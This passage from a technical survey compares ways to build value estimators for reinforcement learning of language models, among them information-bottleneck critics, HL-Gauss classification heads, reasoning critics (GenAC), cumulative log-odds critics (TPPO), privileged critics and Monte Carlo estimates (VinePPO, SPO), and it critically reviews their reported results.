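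Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, try to make the critic filter out this noise in two ways. The first is an information bottleneck. The critic converts its input $x$ into a random code $z$, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on $x$, and predicts the return $y$ from the code alone. Its loss is

$$-\log q(y \mid z) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

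The second term penalises codes that carry a lot of information about the input, so the critic should keep only what helps it predict returns. The other change gives the critic a frozen language modelling head and adds losses on tokens where that head is uncertain or assigns the actual token a low probability. These losses are meant to keep the critic's representation tied to the meaning of the text.

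On a dialogue dataset with a learned reward model, PPO and GRPO collapsed to average scores of 40.13% and 36.17%, while VRPO reached 83.80%. The baselines' answers also grew much longer, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a flaw in the reward model that favours longer answers. VRPO's average answer length stayed between 94 and 95. The comparison tests VRPO as a whole, so it does not show which of its two changes helped.

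A better critic has limited ability to correct such a reward. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic is only a baseline, so if the reward model overrates long answers, training will favour them whatever the critic predicts, although a steadier critic may slow the drift towards them. The critic can counteract the bias on average only when $\lambda$ is below 1, because its own predictions then determine part of the credit. The answers were also short, so the results are limited evidence about noise in long reasoning.

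### Classification instead of regression

Other researchers change the critic's loss. *Start Classifying* replaces the single output of the value head with 101 probabilities, one for each of 101 narrow value ranges, or bins, between −0.1 and 1.1. The target is a narrow bell curve centred on the return, which spreads the probability over two or three neighbouring bins, and the critic trains with the cross-entropy loss used for classification. This target is known as HL-Gauss. PPO still receives a single value, the average of the bin centres $z_i$ weighted by their probabilities:

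$$\hat V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{101} p_i(s)\, z_i.$$

PPO is otherwise unchanged, so the comparison tests only the critic's head and loss. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several versions of the critic and averaged the results over five mathematics competitions.

| Critic's training target | Average accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
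| Two bins, right or wrong | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| 101 bins, all weight on one bin | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| 101 bins, weight split between two neighbours | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| 101 bins, bell curve | 18.74 | 48.06 |

One proposed explanation is that, for a single token, the gradient from a head with one output can push the hidden state only along the direction $w$, while a head with 101 outputs can combine 101 directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with all weight on one bin also has 101 outputs and scored lower on average than squared error. The shape of the target matters more. When the curve's standard deviation rose from 0.009 to 0.012, average accuracy fell to 17.00, which removed more than half of the gain. The improvement also appeared with a 4-billion-parameter model, in mathematics with a code tool and in question answering with search, but was only about two points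 in each case.

The paper also checked the critics' values against 256 sampled continuations from each of 7,680 partial solutions. The bell-curve critic's squared error was 19.4% lower than the ordinary critic's. The gap was largest on partial solutions that were more likely to fail than succeed, where the ordinary critic's values were often far too high.

Another piece of evidence, from AIME 2024, is less convincing. The ordinary critic gave correct responses an average advantage of 0.227 and wrong ones −0.597. The bell-curve critic's averages were 0.458 and −0.466, and the paper treats their similar size as a sign of balanced learning. But a calibrated critic's advantages average zero overall, so if a share $p$ of responses is correct, the ratio of the wrong responses' average to the correct ones', ignoring sign, should be $p/(1-p)$. That is 1 only when half of the responses are correct.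 The ordinary critic's ratio of 2.63 would fit a success rate of about 72%, but the policy succeeded on about a third of its attempts at these problems. That critic was probably too optimistic, even though the averages exclude problems that the policy always or never solved.

Because the advantage is the reward minus the prediction, the same averages also give each critic's mean prediction. The ordinary critic predicted 0.77 for correct responses and 0.60 for wrong ones, while the bell-curve critic predicted 0.54 and 0.47. The bell-curve critic's values were less inflated but also closer together, so it was better calibrated but no better at telling correct responses from wrong ones.

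Better calibration may not improve credit assignment within a response. In the fixed-policy test in *TPPO*, a classification loss barely helped. That loss did not use the bell-curve target, but the result fits the argument in *Bringing Value Models Back* that a single forward pass is too weak to estimate value well.

### Removing one change at a time

*VAPO* combines seven changes to PPO, and its ablation study shows how much they depend on each other. The study uses a base model with 32 billion parameters and reports average accuracy on AIME 2024.

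| Change removed from the full recipe | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33 | 27 |
| Length-adaptive λ | 45 | 15 |
| Higher upper clipping limit for the policy | 46 | 14 |
| Equal weight for every token in the policy loss | 53 | 7 |
| Extra imitation loss on correct responses | 54 | 6 |
| Sixteen responses per prompt instead of one | 55 | 5 |
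| None | 60 | 0 |

Removing either of the first two changes hurts performance the most, which supports Yuan and colleagues' explanations for PPO's collapse. The drop from removing separate $\lambda$ settings is also better evidence than theirs that the critic needs $\lambda = 1$, because *VAPO* attributes that drop to the decay of the reward signal.

The drops add up to 123 points, but the full recipe scores only 55 points more than plain PPO, which scored 5. The changes therefore overlap or rely on one another. Without value pretraining, for example, the run collapses much as plain PPO does and scores only 6 points higher. The study measures how much each change contributes when the other six are present, but not how much it would add to plain PPO on its own.

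## Critics that reason, add up evidence or see the answer

The fixes in the previous section mostly kept the critic's basic design, a network that reads the prompt and partial response and outputs a value in one pass. In 2026, researchers also tried other designs. *Bringing Value Models Back* lets the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a value. *TPPO* turns the critic's output at each token into an adjustment to a running estimate. Venkatraman and colleagues give the critic information that the policy never sees, such as the correct answer.

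### How hard a value can be to compute

The case for a critic that reasons starts from a result in complexity theory. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) built a family of decision problems with simple rules and a best strategy that is easy to compute, but values that are hard to compute. Each problem contains a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed inputs. At each step the agent picks a gate, and the environment fills in the gate's output if its inputs are already known. The agent earns a reward if the circuit's last gate outputs 1.

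The value at the start is therefore positive only if the circuit outputs 1, so predicting it means evaluating the circuit. This task is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input size. Most theorists believe that parallel computing cannot speed up such problems much.

A single pass through a transformer is a highly parallel computation, because the number of layers stays the same however long the text is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class computed by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates compare a weighted sum with a threshold. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) shows that the same limit holds for precision far beyond what real hardware uses.

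If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no one-shot critic can compute the values in the circuit problems at every size. A critic that writes text first avoids this limit, because each new token takes another pass through the network and can build on earlier tokens. With polynomially many written steps, a transformer can solve every problem in P. *Bringing Value Models Back* concludes that one-shot critics may lack the expressive power to represent values, and that making them larger should not help much.

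The theory supports a weaker conclusion. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes super-polynomial lower bounds for general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. The result also concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out a small average error on competition mathematics. It describes how the computation grows with input length, so it sets no limit for a particular 8-billion-parameter critic reading a few thousand tokens.

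The hard values in these problems are those of an optimal agent, whereas a critic has to predict how often the current policy will succeed, mistakes included. Beyond their constructed problems, Feng and Zhong trained small networks on four simulated robot tasks and found that the value was harder to approximate than the policy or the environment's dynamics in every setting. Those networks were far smaller than language models, and the tasks involved no text.

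Theory and measurements also differ on where values are hardest to predict. Feng and Zhong argue that early values are the hardest, since the value at the last step is just the reward. But Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the PPO critic's error grew over the course of the response. One possible reason is that the circuit agent's reward is visible in the state, while a mathematics reward depends on a reference answer that the critic is not given, so even at the last token the critic still has to predict whether the answer is right.

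### A critic that writes before it scores

*Bringing Value Models Back* presents Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), which keeps the critic's language modelling head so that the critic can write text. The prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, and the policy's size and average success rate (8 billion parameters and 0.29 in the paper's example). The critic is instructed to judge the problem's difficulty, infer the policy's ability from its partial solution, and look for progress, errors or confusion. It then rates the chance of success with a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to give the value.

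During training, the success rate in the prompt is a running average of recent rewards, so it rises as the policy improves. The paper calls this In-Context Conditioning.

Writing an estimate for every token would be far too slow, so GenAC splits each response into segments at full stops and line breaks outside formulas. It merges short segments until each has at least 64 tokens. Segments average about 120 tokens, and every token in a segment shares one value. GenAC doesn't use the critic for the value at the start of a response, because it samples eight responses per prompt and can estimate that value from their rewards.

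The 11-point scale reduces average accuracy only slightly. If the true values are spread evenly, rounding them to the nearest tenth adds about 0.0008 to the squared error. But a single score cannot express a change in value smaller than 0.1, and most reasoning steps barely change the value.

The critic trains in two stages before the policy starts to learn. In the first, it imitates reasoning that GPT-5 wrote about partial solutions to 12,800 problems. In the second, it learns from the outcomes of the policy's responses through REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which here treats the critic's own text as the response to be rewarded. If the critic predicts $\hat v$ and the policy's response earns $r$, the critic's reward is

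$$R_v = 1 - (r - \hat v)^2,$$

or 0 if its text contains no valid score. As with an ordinary critic's squared-error loss, the best prediction on average is the true value. If the true value is 0.7, a score of 7 earns 0.79 on average, a score of 6 earns 0.78 and a score of 10 earns 0.70. The outcome of a single response matters much more than these small differences, since a score of 7 earns 0.91 after a success and 0.51 after a failure. The critic therefore needs many examples to learn fine distinctions.

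The table shows the mean squared error against sampled values after each stage, with and without the facts about the policy in the prompt.

| Critic | With facts about the policy | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

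GPT-5 is much better at mathematics than the policy but is a poor critic of it. An 8-billion-parameter model may fail at a step that GPT-5 would complete easily, so judging the solution is not enough to predict how this policy will finish it. The critic learned most of what it needed from reinforcement learning on the policy's actual outcomes. Without the imitation stage, its error still fell to 0.056, although the length of its reasoning fluctuated more.

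A one-shot critic had an error of 0.067 on the same kind of problem. The reasoning critic beat it even without the facts about the policy, but those facts account for nearly half of its total improvement. Only the reasoning critic received them in this comparison, though a one-shot critic could also take them as input.

Reasoning critics also became steadily more accurate as their size grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and their results varied much less between random seeds. One-shot critics showed neither pattern. This fits the complexity argument but could have another explanation, since checking each step in writing could help a critic even on problems that are easy in theory.

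The reasoning critic was also better at choosing between alternative next segments. The table shows the share of problems on which each critic picked the candidate with the highest sampled value.

| Candidates | Random choice | One-shot critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

With eight candidates, the reasoning critic was right about 2.7 times as often as chance, compared with 1.6 times for the one-shot critic. It did better even though it had only 11 possible scores, which makes ties likely.

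Its advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems. *Bringing Value Models Back* trained both critics on problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset, then measured their errors on other datasets.

| Test problems | One-shot critic's error | Reasoning critic's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, as in training | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500 | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
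| GPQA | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

Noise in the sampled values adds equally to both critics' expected errors, so the true relative improvements are somewhat larger. If the prompts gave the success rate for each new dataset, that could explain part of the transfer, since a critic could tell from the rate alone that AIME problems are hard for this policy.

### What the reasoning critic did for the policy

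*Bringing Value Models Back* trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps with each method and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. VC-PPO, the recipe of Yuan and colleagues, uses a pretrained one-shot critic and separate $\lambda$ settings.

| Method | Main run | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.22 | 49.96 |
| VC-PPO | 50.39 | 50.85 |
| GenAC | 51.90 | one run only |

GenAC beats VC-PPO by 1.5 points in the main comparison, but by 1.05 points against the average of three VC-PPO runs and 0.67 against the best of them. The 1.05-point lead comes entirely from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and GenAC scored slightly lower on the other four benchmarks together. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain in policy performance is much less certain than the gain in value accuracy. The paper reports that GenAC's margin was still growing late in training, and longer runs with several seeds would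 test that.

The extra text takes a lot of compute. By the paper's estimate, GRPO uses 10 units of compute per response token, with 2 for generating the token, 2 for recording its probability and 6 for training the policy on it. An ordinary PPO critic adds 8. GenAC's critic writes about 300 tokens for each 120-token segment, so it processes about 3.5 tokens for every response token, which adds 28. GenAC's total is 38 units, about 2.1 times as many as PPO and 3.8 times as many as GRPO.

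These figures assume 33 segments in a 4,000-token response. Coarser feedback, with 10 segments, would reduce the compute to about 2.4 times that of GRPO. This estimate is calculated rather than measured in a training run, so it is unclear how much of the policy's gain would remain.

### Adding up evidence token by token

*TPPO* (Tracking-Value PPO) keeps the one-shot critic, which takes little compute, and needs no extra sampling. It treats each new token as evidence about whether the response will succeed.

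When the reward is 0 or 1, the value $V(s_t)$ is the probability of success. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the policy writes token $a_t$ next in responses that go on to succeed, and $p_0$ the same probability in responses that go on to fail. The value after the token is the share of responses containing it that succeed, which Bayes' rule gives as

$$V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V(s_t)\,p_1}{V(s_t)\,p_1 + (1-V(s_t))\,p_0}.$$

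Dividing this by the probability of failure after the same token cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} \cdot \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The ratio of success to failure is the odds, so each token multiplies the odds by $p_1/p_0$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) = \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) + \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} v = \log\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

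Suppose half of all continuations succeed, and the policy writes a certain token next in 40% of the successful ones and 10% of the failing ones. The token then appears in 25% of all continuations, and 20% both contain it and succeed, so the value rises from 0.5 to $0.20/0.25 = 0.8$. The odds of success go from 1 to 4 because the token is four times likelier in successful continuations. If the value were already 0.9, a token that was also four times likelier in successful continuations would raise it only to 0.973, but the log-odds would rise by the same $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

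The TPPO critic has the same form as this sum. Its output at the first position sets the starting log-odds, and each later output adds to the total. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the total back into a probability:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big).$$

An ordinary critic predicts each value separately. The cumulative form can still represent any sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but it changes which predictions are easy to learn. Nothing guarantees that its learned outputs match the true ratios.

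The critic still learns only from final outcomes, using cross-entropy, a classification loss that is also lowest at the true value. For a response of $T$ tokens, the gradient for increment $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big).$$

Each increment learns from every prediction that comes after it, but the gradients of two neighbouring increments differ only by $(\hat V(s_i)-R)/T$, which is at most 0.001 in a 1,000-token response. This critic, like an ordinary one, therefore has to compare responses to learn which of two adjacent tokens mattered.

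### Small gains in direction, large gains in policy

With a fixed policy, the cumulative critic in *TPPO* correctly predicted the direction of change in the sampled values 52.71% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.67% to 53.77%), compared with 50.70% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. With the noisiest intervals removed, these figures rose to 53.94% and 51.14%. The improvement is probably real, but the cumulative critic got the direction wrong almost half the time.

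The policies improved much more. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Responses per prompt | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4 | n/a | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0 | n/a | 64.1 |

With eight responses per prompt, TPPO scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than PPO. On five coding benchmarks, it beat PPO by an average of 7.0 points with a 9-billion-parameter model. The largest coding gain, 15.5 points on LiveCodeBench, was partly due to a PPO run that left the model worse than before training. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, TPPO scored 3.6 points higher than PPO but less than 1 point higher than GRPO.

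A two-point difference in sign accuracy seems too small to explain gains of this size, but the sign test measures only direction. The advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, which depends on the level of the prediction. The level also improved, since TPPO's predictions on AIME responses had a lower average error than PPO's at every position tested.

The size of the critic's increments also suggests that it follows the level better than sudden changes. The increments had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in log-odds. Moving a prediction from 0.99 to 0.01 takes a change of 9.2, or about 4,600 increments of that size in the same direction. Unless a few increments are far larger than typical, the critic can only lower its estimate gradually and cannot follow a collapse like the one after the false claim about $\sin^2 x = 0$.

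Another measurement is weak evidence of a better critic, though it seems to match the policy gains more closely. *TPPO* computed reference advantages from sampled values and counted how often each critic's advantages had the same sign. From the second checkpoint on, TPPO's critic agreed with the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. But if a prediction lies strictly between 0 and 1, $R - \hat V(s_t)$ is positive for every correct response and negative for every wrong one. TPPO's sigmoid keeps its predictions in that range, so a critic that always predicted 0.5 would get the same score on the same responses.

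An ordinary critic can predict values above 1 or below 0, which flips the sign of the advantage. Each method was also scored on its own policy's responses. Under PPO, the sampled value changed in only about half of the intervals, compared with about 70% under TPPO. This suggests that more of PPO's sampled values were exactly 0 or 1, where the reference advantage is often zero and no bounded critic can match its sign. Cosine similarity between the critics' advantages and the reference advantages does depend on the size of the predictions, and TPPO's was 0.05 to 0.12 higher than PPO's at the last four checkpoints.

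More stable training probably also contributed to TPPO's gain. Its policy gradients were smaller than PPO's, and its responses stayed more varied. An ordinary critic with the cross-entropy loss beat plain PPO but not TPPO, so the loss explains only part of the gain. The cumulative critic with a squared-error loss did badly from early in training, so the cumulative design is not robust on its own.

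Better estimates of prompt difficulty don't seem to be enough either. SPPO, which gives every token in a response the same learned baseline for the prompt, scored 35.6 and 38.0 on the two base models, about the same as GRPO.

The baselines may also have been weak. TPPO's 8-billion-parameter policy scored 25.8 on AIME 2024, 85.4 on MATH-500 and 50.2 on OlympiadBench. The GRPO run in *Bringing Value Models Back*, which started from the same model, scored 26.5, 87.2 and 52.9. TPPO was well ahead on Minerva, another shared benchmark, and the two studies used different training data and evaluation settings. Still, the comparison suggests that some of TPPO's gain came from avoiding an early plateau that other GRPO runs also avoid.

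*TPPO* also tested the policy's $\lambda$ at 0, 0.95 and 1, and TPPO beat PPO at each value. The result at 0 is the most informative, because the critic's predicted changes then determine the credit for every segment except the last. The method assumes rewards of 0 or 1, so it would need changes to work with the graded scores of RLHF.

### A critic that sees the answer

In GenAC and TPPO, the critic has to work out whether a partial solution is right. In RLVR, the training system often has the correct answer because the checker needs it. Venkatraman and colleagues give this answer to the critic but not to the policy, and call the result a privileged value function. Robotics researchers had used the same idea in simulators, where the critic received the full state and the policy received only camera images.

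The policy gradient stays unbiased if the extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. The baseline is then the same whichever token the policy chooses, so the usual proof still applies. Reference answers, proof sketches, correct code patches, grading rubrics and sibling responses (other responses to the same prompt, with their rewards) all meet this condition.

A critic should not see the response's later tokens, its final reward, or later feedback on it from a checker or an environment. A critic that saw the final reward could predict it perfectly, so every advantage at $\lambda = 1$ would be $R - R = 0$ and the policy would learn nothing. Later tokens cause a milder version of the same problem. If the response admits a mistake two sentences after making it, a critic that reads ahead can predict failure before the mistake is made, which removes most of the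 penalty for making it.

Write $h_t$ for the text so far and $z$ for the extra information. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that extra information can never increase the error of an ideal critic:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_t, z])^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h_t])^2\big].$$

Reference answers and sibling responses usually wouldn't improve an ideal critic's predictions. The problem normally determines its own answer, and independent attempts by the same policy add nothing to what an ideal critic already knows about how this attempt will end. Real critics benefit because the extra information saves them work. In the prime-sum problem, a critic that knows the answer is 77 can compare it with the policy's total instead of adding up the primes. GenAC's critic has to write out that kind of work.

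Self-distillation also uses information that the policy lacks. A copy of the model receives the extra information, and the policy learns to imitate that copy. This changes the training objective and can push the policy towards reasoning it could not produce alone. A privileged critic at $\lambda = 1$ avoids this because it changes only the noise in the gradient estimate. However, self-distillation can learn from feedback on the finished response, which a privileged critic must not read.

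### Results on puzzles and code

Venkatraman and colleagues compared three baselines in otherwise matched training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model: the group mean, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic. Both critics used $\lambda = 1$.

| Task | Responses per prompt | Extra information for the critic | Result in training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | Correct answer | Privileged critic best; ordinary critic levelled off earlier |
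| Reasoning Gym | 8 | Correct answer | Privileged critic slightly ahead; both critics beat the group mean |
| CodeIO | 4 | Three other responses and their rewards | Privileged critic best; ordinary critic slightly below the group mean |
| Sudoku | 4 | Solved grid | Privileged critic best, with the largest gain over the ordinary critic |

CodeIO asks the model to predict a program's output from its input, or to find an input that produces a given output. In the Sudoku task, the policy fills in one cell per turn over a response of up to 32,768 tokens. To judge a half-filled grid, an ordinary critic has to determine whether the grid can still be completed, which can mean solving most of the puzzle. A critic that is given the solved grid can check each cell directly.

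The privileged critics' lead in explained variance and their gains in reward were both smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses per prompt and largest on Sudoku. Four settings are too few to establish a relationship, but reduced noise should produce this pattern.

Sibling rewards also reveal how hard the prompt is, so the critics could have explained more variance without assigning credit better within a response. On CodeIO, the privileged critic beat the group-mean baseline, which also used the siblings' rewards. The critic may have tracked the response's progress, or it may only have estimated difficulty better. The average of three sibling rewards has a standard error of up to 0.29, so combining it with the critic's own estimate of difficulty would already improve the estimate. Comparing the critics' predictions with sampled continuations would distinguish the two explanations.

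These gains required more hardware. The group-mean runs used two to four nodes of eight GPUs, and the critic runs used two more nodes in each task, one to train the critic and one to compute its predictions. This doubled the hardware on Reasoning Gym with eight responses per prompt. The comparison between the two kinds of critic is fairer because both had the same nodes and training settings, though a privileged critic may have more text to read. On CodeIO, where a response can have 8,192 tokens, the three sibling responses can total 24,576 tokens. Each curve averages only two or three seeds.

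Venkatraman and colleagues suggest, as future work, a critic that both reasons and has privileged information, perhaps with tools that the policy cannot use. The combination could work well, because most of GenAC's extra computation goes into the text its critic writes, and a critic that knew the answer might need to write much less.

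## Monte Carlo value estimates in place of a critic

Critics that reason or are given the answer predict success better than ordinary ones, but they need more computation or more hardware. A training system can also estimate the value of a partial response without a learned critic, by sampling endings for it and averaging their rewards. Researchers use this method with many endings to test critics. VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses it during training with far fewer endings per estimate.

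### Returning to an earlier state

To sample several futures from one state, the system must be able to return to that state. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) used this idea for simulated robots and Atari games. It introduced TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update moves the policy. In TRPO's "vine" variant, the policy first plays out complete trajectories. The system then picks states along them, tries several actions from each, and simulates a short branch after every action.

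Comparing branches from the same state gives much better advantage estimates than single trajectories do, but it takes far more simulator calls. It also works only if the system can be restored to any state, which isn't possible with a physical robot. The vine variant, which uses this branching, had no clear overall advantage over single trajectories on seven Atari games, scoring higher on two, lower on four and the same on one, with a single run per game.

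Restoring an intermediate state is easy in text generation because the state is the text itself. If a language model receives a prompt and the first 200 tokens of its own answer, its next-token probabilities are the same as when it first reached that point. Outside agent tasks, the system has nothing else to restore.

### The VinePPO algorithm

VinePPO changes only how PPO computes advantages:

1. The policy writes a response, and the checker scores it.
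2. Simple rules split the response into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation, and split long steps again at points such as equals signs.
3. At the start of each step, the current policy writes $K$ fresh continuations. Their average reward is the value estimate $\hat V_{\text{MC}}$ for that point.
4. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. For the last step, the response's actual reward takes the place of the estimate after it.
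5. Every token in a step receives that step's advantage, and PPO updates the policy as usual.

Suppose a response has three steps and ends in a wrong answer. With $K = 9$ continuations from each point, five succeed from the prompt, six after the first step and two after the second.

| Step | Estimate before it | Estimate after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 0.11 |
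| 2 | 0.67 | 2/9 = 0.22 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 (actual reward) | −0.22 |

The advantages add up to −0.56, which is the reward minus the first estimate. A group baseline of 0.56 would give all three steps an advantage of −0.56, even the first step, which seems to have helped.

The policy gradient is unbiased for any $K$, even $K = 1$. The continuations after a step come from the current policy, so their average reward equals the true value there in expectation. The continuations before the step are independent of the step that the policy actually wrote, so their average is a valid baseline. Together these give

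$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_{\text{MC}} \mid s_j, \text{step}_j\big] = V(s_{j+1}) - V(s_j),$$

which is the true advantage of the step. A critic at $\lambda = 0$ takes the same kind of difference, but it repeats the same error every time it reads the same text, while sampling errors differ each time and average to zero. PPO's clipping and its rescaling of advantages still depart slightly from the exact gradient, as they do with a critic.

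### How noisy the estimates are

With nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.17 for one estimate and 0.24 for the difference between two. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55, the estimated advantage will be positive about half the time, negative about a third of the time and zero otherwise. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05, the size of this effect, would take 200 continuations at each boundary.

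The method can still work because the noise is often much smaller. At a true value of 0.95, the standard error of one estimate is 0.07, and at 0 or 1 it is zero. Once a solution is certain to succeed or fail, the remaining steps get an advantage of exactly zero. Decisive steps also change the estimate by more than noise would. In one solution from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the policy has to find $g(4)$ from a formula for $g(f(x))$. It sets $x = 4$ instead of $f(x) = 4$, and the estimated chance of success falls by 0.6.

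The errors also partly cancel over a batch. If the estimates for 100 similar steps each have a standard error of 0.24, their average has a standard error of 0.024.

Sampling can give less noisy advantage estimates than a perfect critic at $\lambda = 1$. If the value is $p$ both before and after a step, the perfect critic's estimate $R - V$ has variance $p(1-p)$ because it depends on how a single response ends. VinePPO's estimate has variance $2p(1-p)/K$, which is smaller when $K > 2$.

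In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how many continuations it takes to estimate value more accurately than a learned critic. They froze a 3-billion-parameter policy, sampled 20 continuations from each partial response as a reference, and compared the average absolute error of several estimates. One of these, the group average, used 40 responses per prompt. The critic was tested on the same responses it had trained on.

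| Task | Group average | PPO critic | 1 continuation | 2 continuations | 3 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.235 | 0.160 | 0.121 |
| Science | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.272 | 0.188 | 0.134 |
| General questions | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.283 | 0.139 | 0.114 |
| Programming | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.162 | 0.113 | 0.083 |

A value estimate from one continuation is worse than the group average on every task, but an estimate from two is already better than the critic's. Sampled values are accurate enough that researchers also use them as labels to train value probes.

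### Training results and time

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO and RLOO, a relative of GRPO. They also tested repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers and training on pairs of right and wrong answers, neither of which uses a policy gradient with a baseline. All methods used the same number of sampled responses per question, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations.

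VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, and its lead was wider on MATH, the harder dataset. It used the settings tuned for PPO, so the comparison with PPO isolates the effect of the value estimates. VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, which matters when good training problems are scarce.

With the 1.1B model, accuracy rose as $K$ went from 1 to 3 to 9. Each iteration took longer with more continuations, but training reached a given accuracy sooner. The largest $K$ tested was 9, so the best value could be higher.

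The extra sampling made each iteration slower, but VinePPO needed fewer iterations to match PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | PPO, seconds per iteration | VinePPO, seconds per iteration | Reduction in iterations to PPO's peak | Reduction in time to PPO's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the 7B model are consistent, since 2.8 times fewer iterations, each taking 1.87 times as long, give a speedup of about 1.5 times. The same calculation for the 1.1B model gives only 1.9 times, compared with the reported 3.0. The earlier iterations may have been shorter than the run's average, which could explain the gap, but the 3.0-fold speedup is less certain than the 1.51-fold speedup for the 7B model. VinePPO also avoids the memory needed for a second network.

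These results come from short responses, capped at 1,024 tokens. The inference software generated up to 30,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs with the 7B model.

### Placing the estimates where the policy had a choice

Many of VinePPO's boundaries fall between routine steps, where the value barely changes. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's own probabilities to choose better boundaries. A token is a cutpoint if the policy gave it a probability below 0.9, and a new segment starts after every five cutpoints. A token with a probability near 1 can't have a large advantage, so a stretch without cutpoints is unlikely to change the value much. In one word problem, the policy multiplied the price by 600, the number of pine trees, instead of 24, the number of maple trees. It was uncertain at the digit 6, where the mistake began.

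SPO-chain estimates the value at each segment boundary from nine continuations, as VinePPO does. It gives each segment's advantage only to the cutpoints, since they probably caused the change in value. On GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, it reached 56.7% accuracy, versus 45.7% for GRPO. It also beat VinePPO and spent less time generating text. Placing a boundary after every two cutpoints worked slightly better than after every five, and much better than after every 100.

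Sampled values may not explain all of SPO-chain's gain over GRPO. When Guo and colleagues applied the cutpoint rule to GRPO, so that only cutpoints received GRPO's usual advantage, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6% without any value estimates. SPO-chain without the rule scored 55.0%. Sampled values therefore added 9.3 points to ordinary GRPO but only 3.1 points to GRPO with the rule. On MATH with the 7B model, SPO-chain performed about as well as VinePPO with far fewer boundaries.

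### Trees that reuse the continuations

VinePPO and SPO-chain discard their continuations after using them to estimate values, while tree methods such as SPO-tree also train on them. SPO-tree samples six segments from the prompt, six continuations of each segment, and six completions of each of those, which gives 216 responses. A segment's value is the average reward of the responses that contain it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of the segments that share its starting point.

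Sharing text also saves tokens. In the MATH runs, the first two layers have segments of 600 tokens. If every response were 2,000 tokens long, the tree would take 198,000 tokens, compared with 432,000 for 216 independent responses.

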